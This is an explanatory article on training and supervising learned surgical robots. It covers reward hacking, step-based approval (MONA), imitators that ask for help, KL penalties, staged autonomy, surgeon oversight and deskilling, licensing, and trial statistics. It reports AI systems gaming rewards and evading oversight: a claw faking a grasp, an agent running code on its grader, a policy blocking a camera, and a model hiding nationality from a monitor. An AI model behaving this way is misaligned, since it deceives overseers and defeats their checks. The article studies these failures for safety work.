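Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives Goodhart's law as one cause. A measure that seems closely related to the goal may stop being so when a program optimises it strongly. For example, low visible blood loss is a sign of good surgery when surgeons aren't trying to hide the blood, but a program rewarded for it might learn to hide blood instead of preventing its loss.

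*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. One resembles the gauze example. People watched video clips of a robot claw and chose those in which it came closer to grasping an object. The policy trained on their choices learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

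In another case, a version of the game StarCraft II rewarded policies for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which recover over time. The policies learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, instead of destroying the units. After the researchers closed this loophole, the policies found a way to break the simulator.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied how reward hacking changes as policies become more capable. It tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including road traffic and insulin dosing. With five of the rewards, more capable policies did worse on the true goal, and with four of those five the decline was sudden. In the traffic simulation, one flawed reward was the average speed of the cars. Policies with small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while those with larger networks stopped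 it on the ramp so that the other cars didn't have to slow down.

Such sudden changes would be a problem for a hospital that tested one version of a surgical policy and then installed a more capable one. A positive correlation between reward and goal isn't enough protection either. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues studied, the flawed reward and the true one were positively correlated, even in policies that hacked the reward.

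Reward hacking also occurs in current AI agents based on large language models. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes agents that passed checks by restoring a system temporarily instead of making a lasting repair. A surgical equivalent would be to press on a bleeding vessel until the scoring ends. In an earlier version of the *Incident-Arena* test, one agent ran its own code on the machine that graded it. Suspicious behaviour was identified mainly by another AI model, so some cases may be misclassified.

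### Grading each step

A supervisor can also grade the steps a policy takes. This is called process-based supervision, while outcome-based supervision grades only the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school maths problems, using language models that wrote out their working.

A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of answers wrong, about the same as a model trained to imitate human solutions, which got 22.3% wrong. But when the answer was right, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions contained a mistake in the working, compared with 11.4% of the imitator's. In one solution, the outcome-trained model wrote that there are two days in a day and still got the right number of face masks. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the size of the difference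 is uncertain.

Surgical teaching relies heavily on feedback about how an operation was done. An attending will correct a resident who clips a duct before identifying it, even if the patient recovers well. If 0.7% of operations done without the critical view result in a bile duct injury, grading by injury would catch the fault in only 7 of every 1,000, whereas grading the step itself would catch it every time.

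Uesato and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether the final answer would be right, and found that it learned to recognise faulty steps. This suggests that training on outcomes can sometimes teach good technique. But they warn that this result may depend on the subject, because wrong steps in maths rarely lead to the right answer. In surgery, by contrast, a dangerous shortcut usually leads to a good result.

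#### Approval without seeing the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used step grades to prevent reward hacks that need several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action also gets credit for the rewards that follow it. If a policy places gauze early in an operation and the gauze later hides some bleeding, training makes the early placement more likely. In MONA, the policy learns to choose the action a, after observation o, that maximises

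r_now(o, a) + r_approval(o, a)

Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is a supervisor's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happened next. When the machine places the gauze, it gets no immediate reward for the blood the gauze will later hide. A supervisor who sees no good reason for the gauze also gives no approval, even if they don't suspect a trick.

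One test used a simple grid world in which a policy earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in only one box, as intended.

In another test, a language model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost none. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

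This protection failed when approval depended on results. In one version, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application, and approval depended on whether that decision was right. The model again learned to convey nationality through its wording. A surgical supervisor would therefore have to grade each step before knowing how the operation ended.

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, so each step must be small enough for the supervisor to judge before it can do serious harm. Placing a clip might be a suitable step, but the supervisor has to approve a cut before the scissors close. The method also discourages good strategies that the supervisor doesn't understand. In 2016, experts first took Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo for a mistake, but it helped the program win. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. A policy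 trained with MONA could still outperform its supervisor, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised.

None of these tests involved a physical robot. Farquhar and colleagues also don't recommend MONA for current AI systems, where people can usually still detect and correct reward hacking.

### An imitator that asks for help

A policy that copies a surgeon could return control whenever it isn't sure what the surgeon would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator of this kind and proves limits on what it can do. The proofs don't require the task to restart after a mistake, which matters in surgery because an operation can't be restarted.

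The imitator keeps many models of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those that predicted past actions well. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the credible models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the probability that is left:

P(ask) = 1 − Σₐ minₘ m(a | h)

Here m is a credible model and h is everything that has happened so far. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that the surgeon will clip now and a 10% chance that she will keep dissecting, while another gives 30% and 70%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it clips 30% of the time, dissects 10% of the time and asks the surgeon the remaining 60% of the time.

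A number α determines how many models count as credible, and a smaller α includes more. If the correct model of the demonstrator starts with weight w, the probability that it ever drops out of the credible set is at most α/w. While the correct model remains in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never chooses on its own an action the demonstrator would never take in that situation.

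Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the probability of any bad event that would be rare if the demonstrator acted throughout. The bound falls slowly, roughly with the cube of a logarithm, so it is useful only for events that the demonstrator would almost never cause.

The cost is the demonstrator's time. If there are N possible actions, the expected sum of P(ask)³ over all steps is at most

N · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

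Because this sum is finite, requests for help must eventually become rare. In a toy simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for demanding clients, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or 1.5% of the time, and no client left in any of 20 runs. But with the simulation's 17 actions, α of 10⁻¹⁴ and roughly half a million equally weighted models, the formula's upper bound on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to give a hospital a useful limit on how often the robot would ask.

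The proofs also assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which nobody can guarantee for a surgeon. In practice, a robot could compare several networks and ask for help when they disagree, but they might all make the same mistake.

In the maths experiments, Uesato and colleagues let one of their models decline the 30% of problems it was least sure about, and its error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A surgical robot that asked for help at the hardest moments would also have a better record, but the surgeon would have to take over at those moments.

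### Penalties for departing from human behaviour

Another option is to let a policy pursue a reward but penalise it for departing from human behaviour. DEX, the method that used demonstrations to guide exploration, did this with the distance between two movements. Developers of language models often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two policies assign their probabilities. Training then maximises

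E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is a policy trained to imitate people and β is the strength of the penalty. For a single decision, the best policy is

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this result for language models. Suppose the imitation policy covers a bleeding vessel with gauze once in 1,000 times, and doing so earns 7 points more than the alternatives. With β = 1, exp(7) is about 1,100, so the new policy covers the vessel about half the time. If π₀ had given this action a probability of zero, the new policy would never take it.

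The penalty is therefore reliable only if the imitation policy gives the dangerous actions zero probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a learned imitator can't be expected to do this in new situations. A surgeon may know never to pull on a torn vessel, but a policy trained on recordings without torn vessels has no evidence that surgeons avoid it. A cautious imitator gives pulling some probability, which reinforcement learning can then increase.

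They proved a version of this for an idealised imitator. After an event that is new but simple to describe, some policy gets close to the maximum reward for only a small penalty. Adding demonstrations reduces this problem extremely slowly, because new, simple events keep occurring.

They also ran an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The model had a fixed allowance for how far it could depart from its original behaviour over the whole conversation. With the larger of two allowances, it learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the program that judged the replies gave each empty one a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. Switching to silence used up much of the allowance, but staying silent used very little more. Another language model preferred the original teacher in 89% of comparisons.

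A surgical robot penalized for bleeding might learn to hold still for much the same reason. Surgeons often pause, so a policy that imitates them gives some probability to pausing, and a robot that doesn't move causes no new bleeding. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment supports parts of the argument but doesn't directly confirm the theorem.

One proposal is to measure instead how far a policy departs from an imitator that asks for help. As long as its assumptions hold, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so a policy that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large networks.

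Comparing individual actions can also miss small differences that add up. If a robot pulls tissue 0.2 mm further than a surgeon would on each of 50 pulls, every pull looks normal, but together they move the tissue an extra 10 mm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that penalising differences in the situations a policy reaches works better than penalising differences in its actions, and uses simulated glucose control as an example.

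### What a copy inherits

A perfect copy of a surgeon would have the same complication rate as the surgeon. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* compared gallbladder removals in about a million US Medicare patients. A bile duct injury that needed surgical repair within a year followed 0.7% of robotic-assisted operations and 0.2% of laparoscopic ones. A policy that perfectly copied the average surgeon in the robotic group would cause such an injury in about 70 of every 10,000 patients.

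Differences in patients' health don't seem to explain the gap. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found that bile duct injuries occurred in 0.47% of low-risk patients and 1.03% of high-risk patients who had robotic-assisted surgery, each about three times the laparoscopic rate for the same risk group.

Inexperience may explain more of the gap in injury rates between robotic and laparoscopic surgery. In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than 10 robotic gallbladder removals. The study estimated that they would need 300 to 450 to match the laparoscopic injury rate. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, cites studies in which experienced robotic surgeons had major injury rates of 0.0% to 0.1%. *A single-center experience of over 600 cases of robotic cholecystectomy* reports no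 major bile duct injuries and cites an analysis of more than 22,000 patients that found no difference between the two methods. A machine that copies surgeons might therefore cause 70 injuries per 10,000 operations or no more than 10, depending on whose recordings it learns from.

At an injury rate of 0.7%, removing the recordings that ended in injury would take out only seven in 1,000 and leave most examples of the risky habits that caused those injuries. Researchers would also have to grade the technique in the remaining recordings, including those of operations that went well.

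A system trained to imitate a surgeon may be steadier than the surgeon if occasional slips average out in training, but pure imitation doesn't train it to find a better technique. Rewarding outcomes can lead to better techniques, as it did for AlphaGo. But the rules of Go define exactly what counts as winning, so a surprising move that leads to a win is a good one. An unfamiliar surgical technique that scores well might be an improvement or might exploit a flaw in the reward, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

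### Emergencies and unfamiliar anatomy

Besides the risk of compounding errors, a cloned policy has no measure of harm. If an artery tears in a way that no recording shows, the policy still produces a movement, but nothing in its training marked blood loss as bad. A policy trained with a reward may do no better, since it usually stops receiving the reward once training ends. But its developers could include torn arteries in the simulator and penalise blood loss without knowing the best response, whereas imitation requires someone to demonstrate a good response first.

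A simulator can start 1,000 attempts with a torn artery, each with the tear in a different place, whereas a surgeon may not tear a patient's artery to record a demonstration of how to respond. But if the simulated bleeding is unrealistic, the policy may learn a response that fails in a patient.

Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to look for emergencies that people haven't thought of. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes a program that learns to create high-risk situations for a mobile robot in simulation. The same approach could search for arrangements of the duct and artery in which a copied policy cuts the wrong one. Such a testing program can hack its reward, for example by exploiting a simulator fault or repeatedly collecting points for minor risks.

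A copied policy can also look competent while it fails, because its movements may be just as smooth and human-like when it reaches for the wrong tube. An attending can often tell from a resident's hesitation that something is wrong, but a robot may give no such warning. A policy trained from human judgements can mislead observers too, as happened with the claw that only appeared to grasp an object.

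### Which risks each method removes

| Method | Risk it removes or reduces | Risk that remains or moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Copying surgeons | Strategies no surgeon would use, in situations like those recorded | The surgeons' own complications, and the copy's mistakes in unfamiliar situations |
| Pursuing a reward in a simulator | Harm to patients during practice, and lack of practice in emergencies | Mistakes in the reward or the simulator, which affect patients later |
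| Approval of each step | Reward hacks that need several steps | Hacks within one step, and the supervisor's misjudgements |
| An imitator that asks for help | Actions the surgeon would never take, if one of its models is correct | Difficult moments, which return to the surgeon |
| A reward with a penalty for departing from human behaviour | Actions the imitation policy completely rules out | Dangerous actions to which it gives even a small probability |

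Copying is probably the safer way to start on a routine task with an established technique, such as clipping a duct that a surgeon has already exposed, provided the demonstrators have low injury rates. Their recordings contain many precautions that a programmer would otherwise have to write into a reward. This advantage largely disappears for a bleeding emergency that has rarely been recorded, where a simulator may be the only place a policy can gain experience before its first patient.

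None of the surgical studies described here compared injury rates between a robot trained by imitation and one trained by reward on the same task and tissue. The claim that copying is safer therefore rests mainly on theory and on experiments outside surgery.

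## How is a trained robot supervised and given more independence?

A robot could gain independence in stages, as a surgical resident does. It would first predict the surgeon's next action without moving, then propose actions, perform one step under supervision, perform several linked steps, and finally work on more patients in more hospitals. Researchers have tried several of these stages separately, but no surgical robot with a learned policy appears to have gone through them all.

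| Stage | What to measure | Who decides on promotion | What sends the robot back | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent prediction | Agreement with the surgeon's actions and their timing | The developers, using limits they set in advance | False predictions of dangerous actions, such as cutting | Tests on recordings |
| Proposing actions | How often surgeons accept, change or reject a proposal | The surgeons who judged the proposals | Proposals that would have caused an injury | Planned motion, such as STAR's stitches |
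| One step under watch | Success, tissue damage and every instance of help | The supervising surgeon and a hospital committee | A serious error, or more frequent takeovers | Artificial models, removed tissue and live animals |
| Linked steps | Success of the whole sequence and recovery from errors | The same committee | Errors that carry over from one step to the next | Pig gallbladders outside the body, and live rabbits |
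| Wider use | Complications across hospitals and patients | Hospitals and regulators | New kinds of injury, or a change of equipment or software | Only proposed for learned policies |

The decisions in the table follow surgical residency, and most are proposals. In the experiments so far, the developers decided when a policy was ready for the next test. A hospital would need judges who are more independent than the developers, just as residents don't decide their own promotion.

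Silent prediction is the easiest stage to run because a policy can do it on recordings. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, the researchers kept the last 5% of the recordings out of training, and the rabbit policy had to meet limits set in advance when tested on them. Two limits concerned the electric current that cuts the tissue. The rate of false requests for current was 1.9%, with 5% allowed, and the rate of missed requests was 3.2%, with 30% allowed. The limit for false requests was presumably stricter because current at the wrong moment burns tissue, while a missed request usually only causes a delay.

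Passing a silent prediction test isn't enough to earn a policy more independence, because the policy never has to deal with its own mistakes. In the rabbit study's simulator, the versions that predicted the surgeons' movements best were often the most dangerous. Silent prediction can reveal that a policy isn't ready, but showing that it is ready requires a closed-loop test, in which the policy has to respond to the results of its own actions.

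Having a robot propose actions for a person to approve works well when the robot plans far ahead. For example, a person approved STAR's plan before the robot began to sew. But SRT-H produces a new instruction every three seconds, so a surgeon who had to approve each one would make 200 decisions in ten minutes and might soon approve them without much thought. Approval makes more sense before an irreversible step, such as a cut.

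### Safeguards in the rabbit operations

In the operations on live rabbits, the robot performed linked steps while a surgeon could take back control at any moment. Several checks also limited what the policy could do.

At the handover, the surgeon compared six readings of the instruments' positions with the range in the demonstrations. All six were within range in the first rabbit, but only four in the second and third. The check served as a warning but didn't stop the surgeon from handing over control, and the policy completed both operations.

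The problem in the fourth rabbit, where the controller stopped the robot at the handover, was that the arm's joints were bent in a way that left it little room to move. An arm can often hold an instrument in the same place with its joints bent in different ways. The demonstrations came from hand-held instruments and contained nothing about a robot's joints, so comparing the instruments' positions with them could not have revealed this fault. A better handover check would also test whether the arm can make the movements the next step needs.

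The surgeon pressed a key to tell the policy the current phase, because the automatic predictor was right only 24.6% of the time, about as often as choosing among the four phases at random. The researchers blame the endoscope used in the robot operations, whose images differed from those in the training recordings. The predictor was also designed to move only forward, because the phases always come in the same order, so it couldn't go back after jumping ahead too early.

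A good policy can fail if it is given the wrong phase. In simulation, the policy made a full approach in 81% of attempts when given the correct phase, but in only 25% when it relied on a predictor trained on the demonstration videos. The surgeon therefore did part of the robot's task as well as supervising it.

The electric current could switch on only if five conditions held:

1. The policy's output for the current was above a threshold.
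2. The policy requested the current twice in a row.
3. The jaws of the cutting instrument were closed.
4. The system was armed.
5. The operator's safety interlock allowed it.

The second condition filters out brief errors. If a false request had a 2% chance at each step and the steps were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 0.04%. The real protection is weaker, because successive camera images are nearly identical and an error in one is likely to recur in the next. The third condition held throughout the 10.8 seconds that the policy used the current. But none of the five conditions checks which tissue is between the jaws. If the policy had grasped the wrong structure, all five could still have held, and only the surgeon could have prevented the injury.

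The system also monitored the pivot point where each instrument passes through the abdominal wall, and would stop the robot if the shaft strayed more than 5 mm from it. Under the policy's control, the largest deviation was 0.84 mm. Every deviation above 5 mm that day happened while a person was teleoperating the arms. The policy never triggered the limit in a live animal and was in control for only about 66 seconds in total, so the test provides little evidence of how well the limit works in an emergency. An instrument can also stay within this limit and still pull too hard or cut in the wrong place.

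### When the surgeon makes up for the robot's errors

A supervising surgeon can make a robot more successful without taking over. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, studied a task where this happens naturally. In a running suture, a single thread forms all the stitches, and an assistant pulls it taut after each one to keep it from slackening or tangling. They trained a low-cost robot arm to do the assistant's job from 160 demonstrations, totalling less than an hour of recordings.

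Researchers first tested the robot on its own, with a person holding the thread still. The best of four policies, π0, grasped the thread in 15 of 20 attempts (75%). Most of its misses came from errors in judging depth. The same policy then assisted a surgeon sewing a silicone model in five rounds of five stitches each. It succeeded on 23 of the 25 stitches (92%).

The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as one might for a human assistant, provided this didn't slow the work. These nudges turned some near misses into successes. In the two failures, both on the fifth stitch of a round, the gripper was so far off target that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument to correct it.

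The 92% therefore describes the surgeon and the robot together. With so few attempts, some of the improvement over 75% could also be due to chance. A promotion committee would need to know how much the surgeon helped, just as it records how much help a resident needs. If it counted only completed stitches, it might promote a robot that depends on a skilled partner.

### Spoken corrections

Speech is a useful way to supervise a robot during surgery because surgeons are often using both hands, as the surgeon in the suturing trial was. With SRT-H, the surgeon can give a spoken instruction that replaces the one the high-level policy would have chosen. This lets the surgeon correct what the robot is trying to do without controlling its movements directly.

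Spoken corrections are too slow for emergencies. Telling the robot to move its left arm slightly to the right takes a second or two, about as long as one of SRT-H's planned movements. That is fast enough to correct a gripper that is off target in open space, but if the robot is about to cut the wrong tube, the surgeon needs a pedal or button that stops it immediately.

Robots can also misunderstand a command. Most of the research on autonomous assistants that Colan and colleagues reviewed is about robots that control the endoscope, some of which move the camera in response to speech. One system says aloud which command it has recognised, so the surgeon can catch a mistake. Surgeons also want different things from an assistant, a difficulty that came up in 20 of the 32 studies. A robot trained on one surgeon's corrections may learn habits that another surgeon has to correct.

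### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A robot could also ask for help before the surgeon notices a problem. One method measures how far the current situation is from the training data:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

z is a list of numbers that describes the situation, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ measures how much they vary and how they vary together. If z has only one number, D is its distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose an instrument was 80 mm deep on average in the demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 10 mm. A depth of 120 mm then gives D = 4, and the robot could stop and call the surgeon. The handover check in the rabbit study was a simpler version, with a separate range for each reading.

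The robot could also ask for help when several networks disagree. But disagreement can be harmless, for example if one network would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right.

With either method, someone has to set the alarm's sensitivity. The rabbit policy ran five times a second, so a false alarm in 0.1% of steps would mean 18 an hour, and the surgeon might stop taking the alarm seriously. A gentler response is to change the robot's speed. Colan and colleagues describe an assistant robot that adjusts its speed to its confidence in recognising the surgeon's action. Slowing down when confidence is low would give the surgeon more time without interrupting the operation.

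### How much can a watching surgeon prevent?

All these arrangements assume that a surgeon will notice a mistake and stop it in time. While the surgeon reacts, the instrument keeps moving:

distance = speed × (time to notice + time to respond)

The arms in the rabbit study could move at up to 50 mm per second. If a surgeon took 1.5 seconds to notice an error and stop the robot, an instrument at that speed would travel 75 mm. To keep that distance under 5 mm, the robot would have to move no faster than about 3 mm per second near anything it could injure. The 1.5 seconds is an assumption, because none of the surgical robot studies described here measured how long a takeover takes. Surgeons also can't see some mistakes until it's too late; for example, a clip on the wrong tube may look perfectly placed.

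Watching also gets harder as the robot improves. Suppose a robot makes a serious error in one operation in 200. A surgeon who supervises one operation every working day would see about one such error a year, and would have to stay alert through all the other operations.

Evidence from other fields suggests that people pay less attention when they expect a machine to help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments with doctors. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI marked possible growths for them. In the other, doctors were worse at finding cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. Fortune (2025) notes that aviation professionals have also relied too much on automation at the expense of safety. None of these people were supervising a surgical robot,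 but the surgeon's task of watching for a rare error is similar.

### Does using AI weaken a doctor's own skill?

A supervisor must also be able to do the robot's work after taking over. Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors got worse at finding adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous, after they started using AI. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after.

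Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him, and he suspects that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between them probably remained after the adjustment. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how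 long they spent examining each colon. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Another of the study's results supports this caution. When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. This difference could be due to chance, but if the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, one would expect AI to restore at least the old rate. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the second period's rates both with and without AI.

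In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
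|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. The margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with AI and days without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish arrangement is closer to the situation of a surgeon who supervises a robot every day.

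*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The risk could be greater with a surgical robot. AI in colonoscopy points out growths while the doctor still handles the instrument, but a robot would take over the handling too.

### Where future supervisors would learn

Robots will probably first take over the routine steps that residents learn on. Wang and colleagues point out that surgical assistants train through simple tasks such as following a suture. They want robots to relieve assistants without replacing that training.

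Suppose a resident would normally peel 100 gallbladders off the liver during training, and robots now do 80 of them. The resident practises on only the other 20, but as an attending will be expected to take over when the robot fails, probably in a difficult case. This resident would never have learned the skill, unlike an experienced surgeon who forgets it and can relearn it.

The evidence on learning with AI is mixed. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI. Their detection rate stayed somewhat higher afterwards, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors. Three of the seven doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a lasting benefit. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach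 and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies for doctors who had trained with AI, but it included only six doctors.

Hospitals could reserve a share of routine operations for residents, even if the robot does them equally well. They could also have residents practice taking over from a simulated robot that fails at unexpected moments. Residents might have to show that they can perform a step themselves before they supervise a robot doing it. Each of these measures would use up some of the time the robot was supposed to save.

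### Licensing a machine like a trainee

Several experts have proposed treating clinical AI more like a practitioner than a device. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues apply the idea of entrustment to generative AI in the education of health professionals. Entrustment means deciding, as with a resident, which tasks the system may do and how closely someone should watch it.

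In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) consider licences for AI that helps with diagnosis and treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, but mostly for narrow tasks, whereas a large language model can be used for many tasks. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. Bressman and colleagues think it may be too early for such independence.

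Under one proposal, a developer would obtain a licence for its base model, according to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard. The licensing authority would define the system's scope of practice, and the system would have to reach a minimum level of performance within it. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a "digital board" could respond to a complaint by putting the system on probation, requiring a software patch, or suspending or revoking the licence. The board would also keep a public database of disciplined systems.

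The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system with a restricted licence or a high-risk function. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy, for example in lower-risk functions. This arrangement would give developers a reason not to seek independence too early, but it would also leave the supervising surgeon liable for mistakes that nobody could have stopped in time. Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter also support licensing, especially for AI that plans and carries out tasks without supervision.

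These proposals cover clinical AI in general, and nobody appears to have used them to license a surgical robot. They also face a basic objection. An examiner can test surgeons on a few tasks and infer a good deal about how they would do on others, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at similar ones. For example, a surgeon who can follow a suture over a blue drape can also follow one over a bare table.

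In the suture-following study, removing the blue drape reduced π0's success rate from 75% to 50%. Another model, Diffusion Policy, fell from 65% to 10%, and in the other 90% of trials it made no coherent attempt at the thread. An examiner who had tested it only with the drape in place would have had no reason to expect this failure.

Human skill doesn't always transfer either, as prostate surgeons showed when they moved from open to laparoscopic operations. Machines are also easier to test than people, because developers can run the same policy thousands of times in simulation, and a result for one copy applies to every copy on the same equipment. But a fault that the tests miss would also be present in every hospital that uses the policy.

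The objection therefore applies most strongly to a broad licence like a doctor's. A narrow licence could specify the step, the instruments, the endoscope and the software version, and require a new test when any of these changes. Under such a licence, the phase predictor in the rabbit study would have needed a new test when the endoscope images changed.

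## How much evidence is enough before a robot operates on a patient?

SRT-H succeeded in all eight attempts on pig gallbladders outside the body, but that result doesn't rule out a failure rate of one in three. It can justify further tests, and perhaps a supervised attempt at a low-risk step in a patient. Researchers would need thousands of cases to show that a robot injures patients as rarely as surgeons do.

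### What a small trial can show

A 95% confidence interval is the range of success rates that a result leaves plausible. For eight successes in eight, the lower end of the exact interval is the success rate p at which a perfect score would occur only 2.5% of the time:

p⁸ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.63

The interval therefore runs from 63% to 100%. In the rabbit study, the system completed three of four operations, which gives an interval from about 19% to 99%. Counting only the three operations the policy started raises the lower end to only 29%.

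SRT-H completed all 17 steps in each of its eight procedures, or 136 steps in a row. If the steps are independent, this suggests that each one fails less than about 2.2% of the time. But a robot that failed at 2.2% of steps would still fail to finish about 31% of 17-step procedures.

When a robot has never failed, the rule of three gives a quick limit on its failure rate. The largest failure rate p that n successes in a row leave plausible, with 95% confidence, satisfies

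(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 cases, researchers need about 3,000 cases without a failure. If the robot fails once, they need about 4,700 cases.

In the Medicare comparison of gallbladder removals, surgeons caused a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair in 0.2% of laparoscopic operations. A robot would need to complete about 1,500 operations without such an injury to show that its rate is below 0.2%. But a robot as safe as those surgeons would have only a 5% chance of doing so, and a robot with a quarter of their injury rate would still have less than a 50% chance.

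A comparative trial needs even more patients. If surgeons and the robot both have an injury rate of 0.2%, a trial would need roughly 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that the robot doubles the risk. Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting more frequent events, such as errors in technique. The Yale simulator trial needed only 16 residents because it counted errors, though these are only a rough guide to injuries.

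These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble the patients the robot will treat later. Three thousand easy operations at one hospital are weak evidence of how well the robot will operate on inflamed gallbladders at another. The calculations also assume that the robot stays the same, so results from an old version of the policy don't automatically count as evidence for a new one.

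### What tests before the first patient can add

A simulator can run 3,000 attempts without endangering anyone, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to the simulator. The learned simulator for the da Vinci research robot overestimated success rates by an average of 14 percentage points, which is 140 times the 0.1% failure rate that the 3,000 attempts would be meant to rule out.

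Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for showing that a robot is safe. If a policy cuts the wrong tube in a simulator, its developers have a specific failure to investigate on real material. Bench tests can then show whether the camera, software and arms work together, and tests on removed tissue add realistic textures and grip. Only tests on live animals include breathing, bleeding and the days after the operation, when a leak or burn may appear. But laboratory animals are usually young and healthy, so they rarely have the scarring and inflammation that make human gallbladders difficult to operate on. Passing any of these stages mainly justifies moving to the next test, and developers have a strong reason to stop if the robot fails one.

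Supervision can also reduce the number of cases needed before a trial in patients. If a robot makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 100 procedures, and the surgeon stops more than 90% of those errors in time, the injury rate would be below 1 in 1,000. About 300 procedures without a dangerous error would support the claim about the robot. Surgeons stopping 29 out of 29 errors staged in a simulator would support the claim about supervision.

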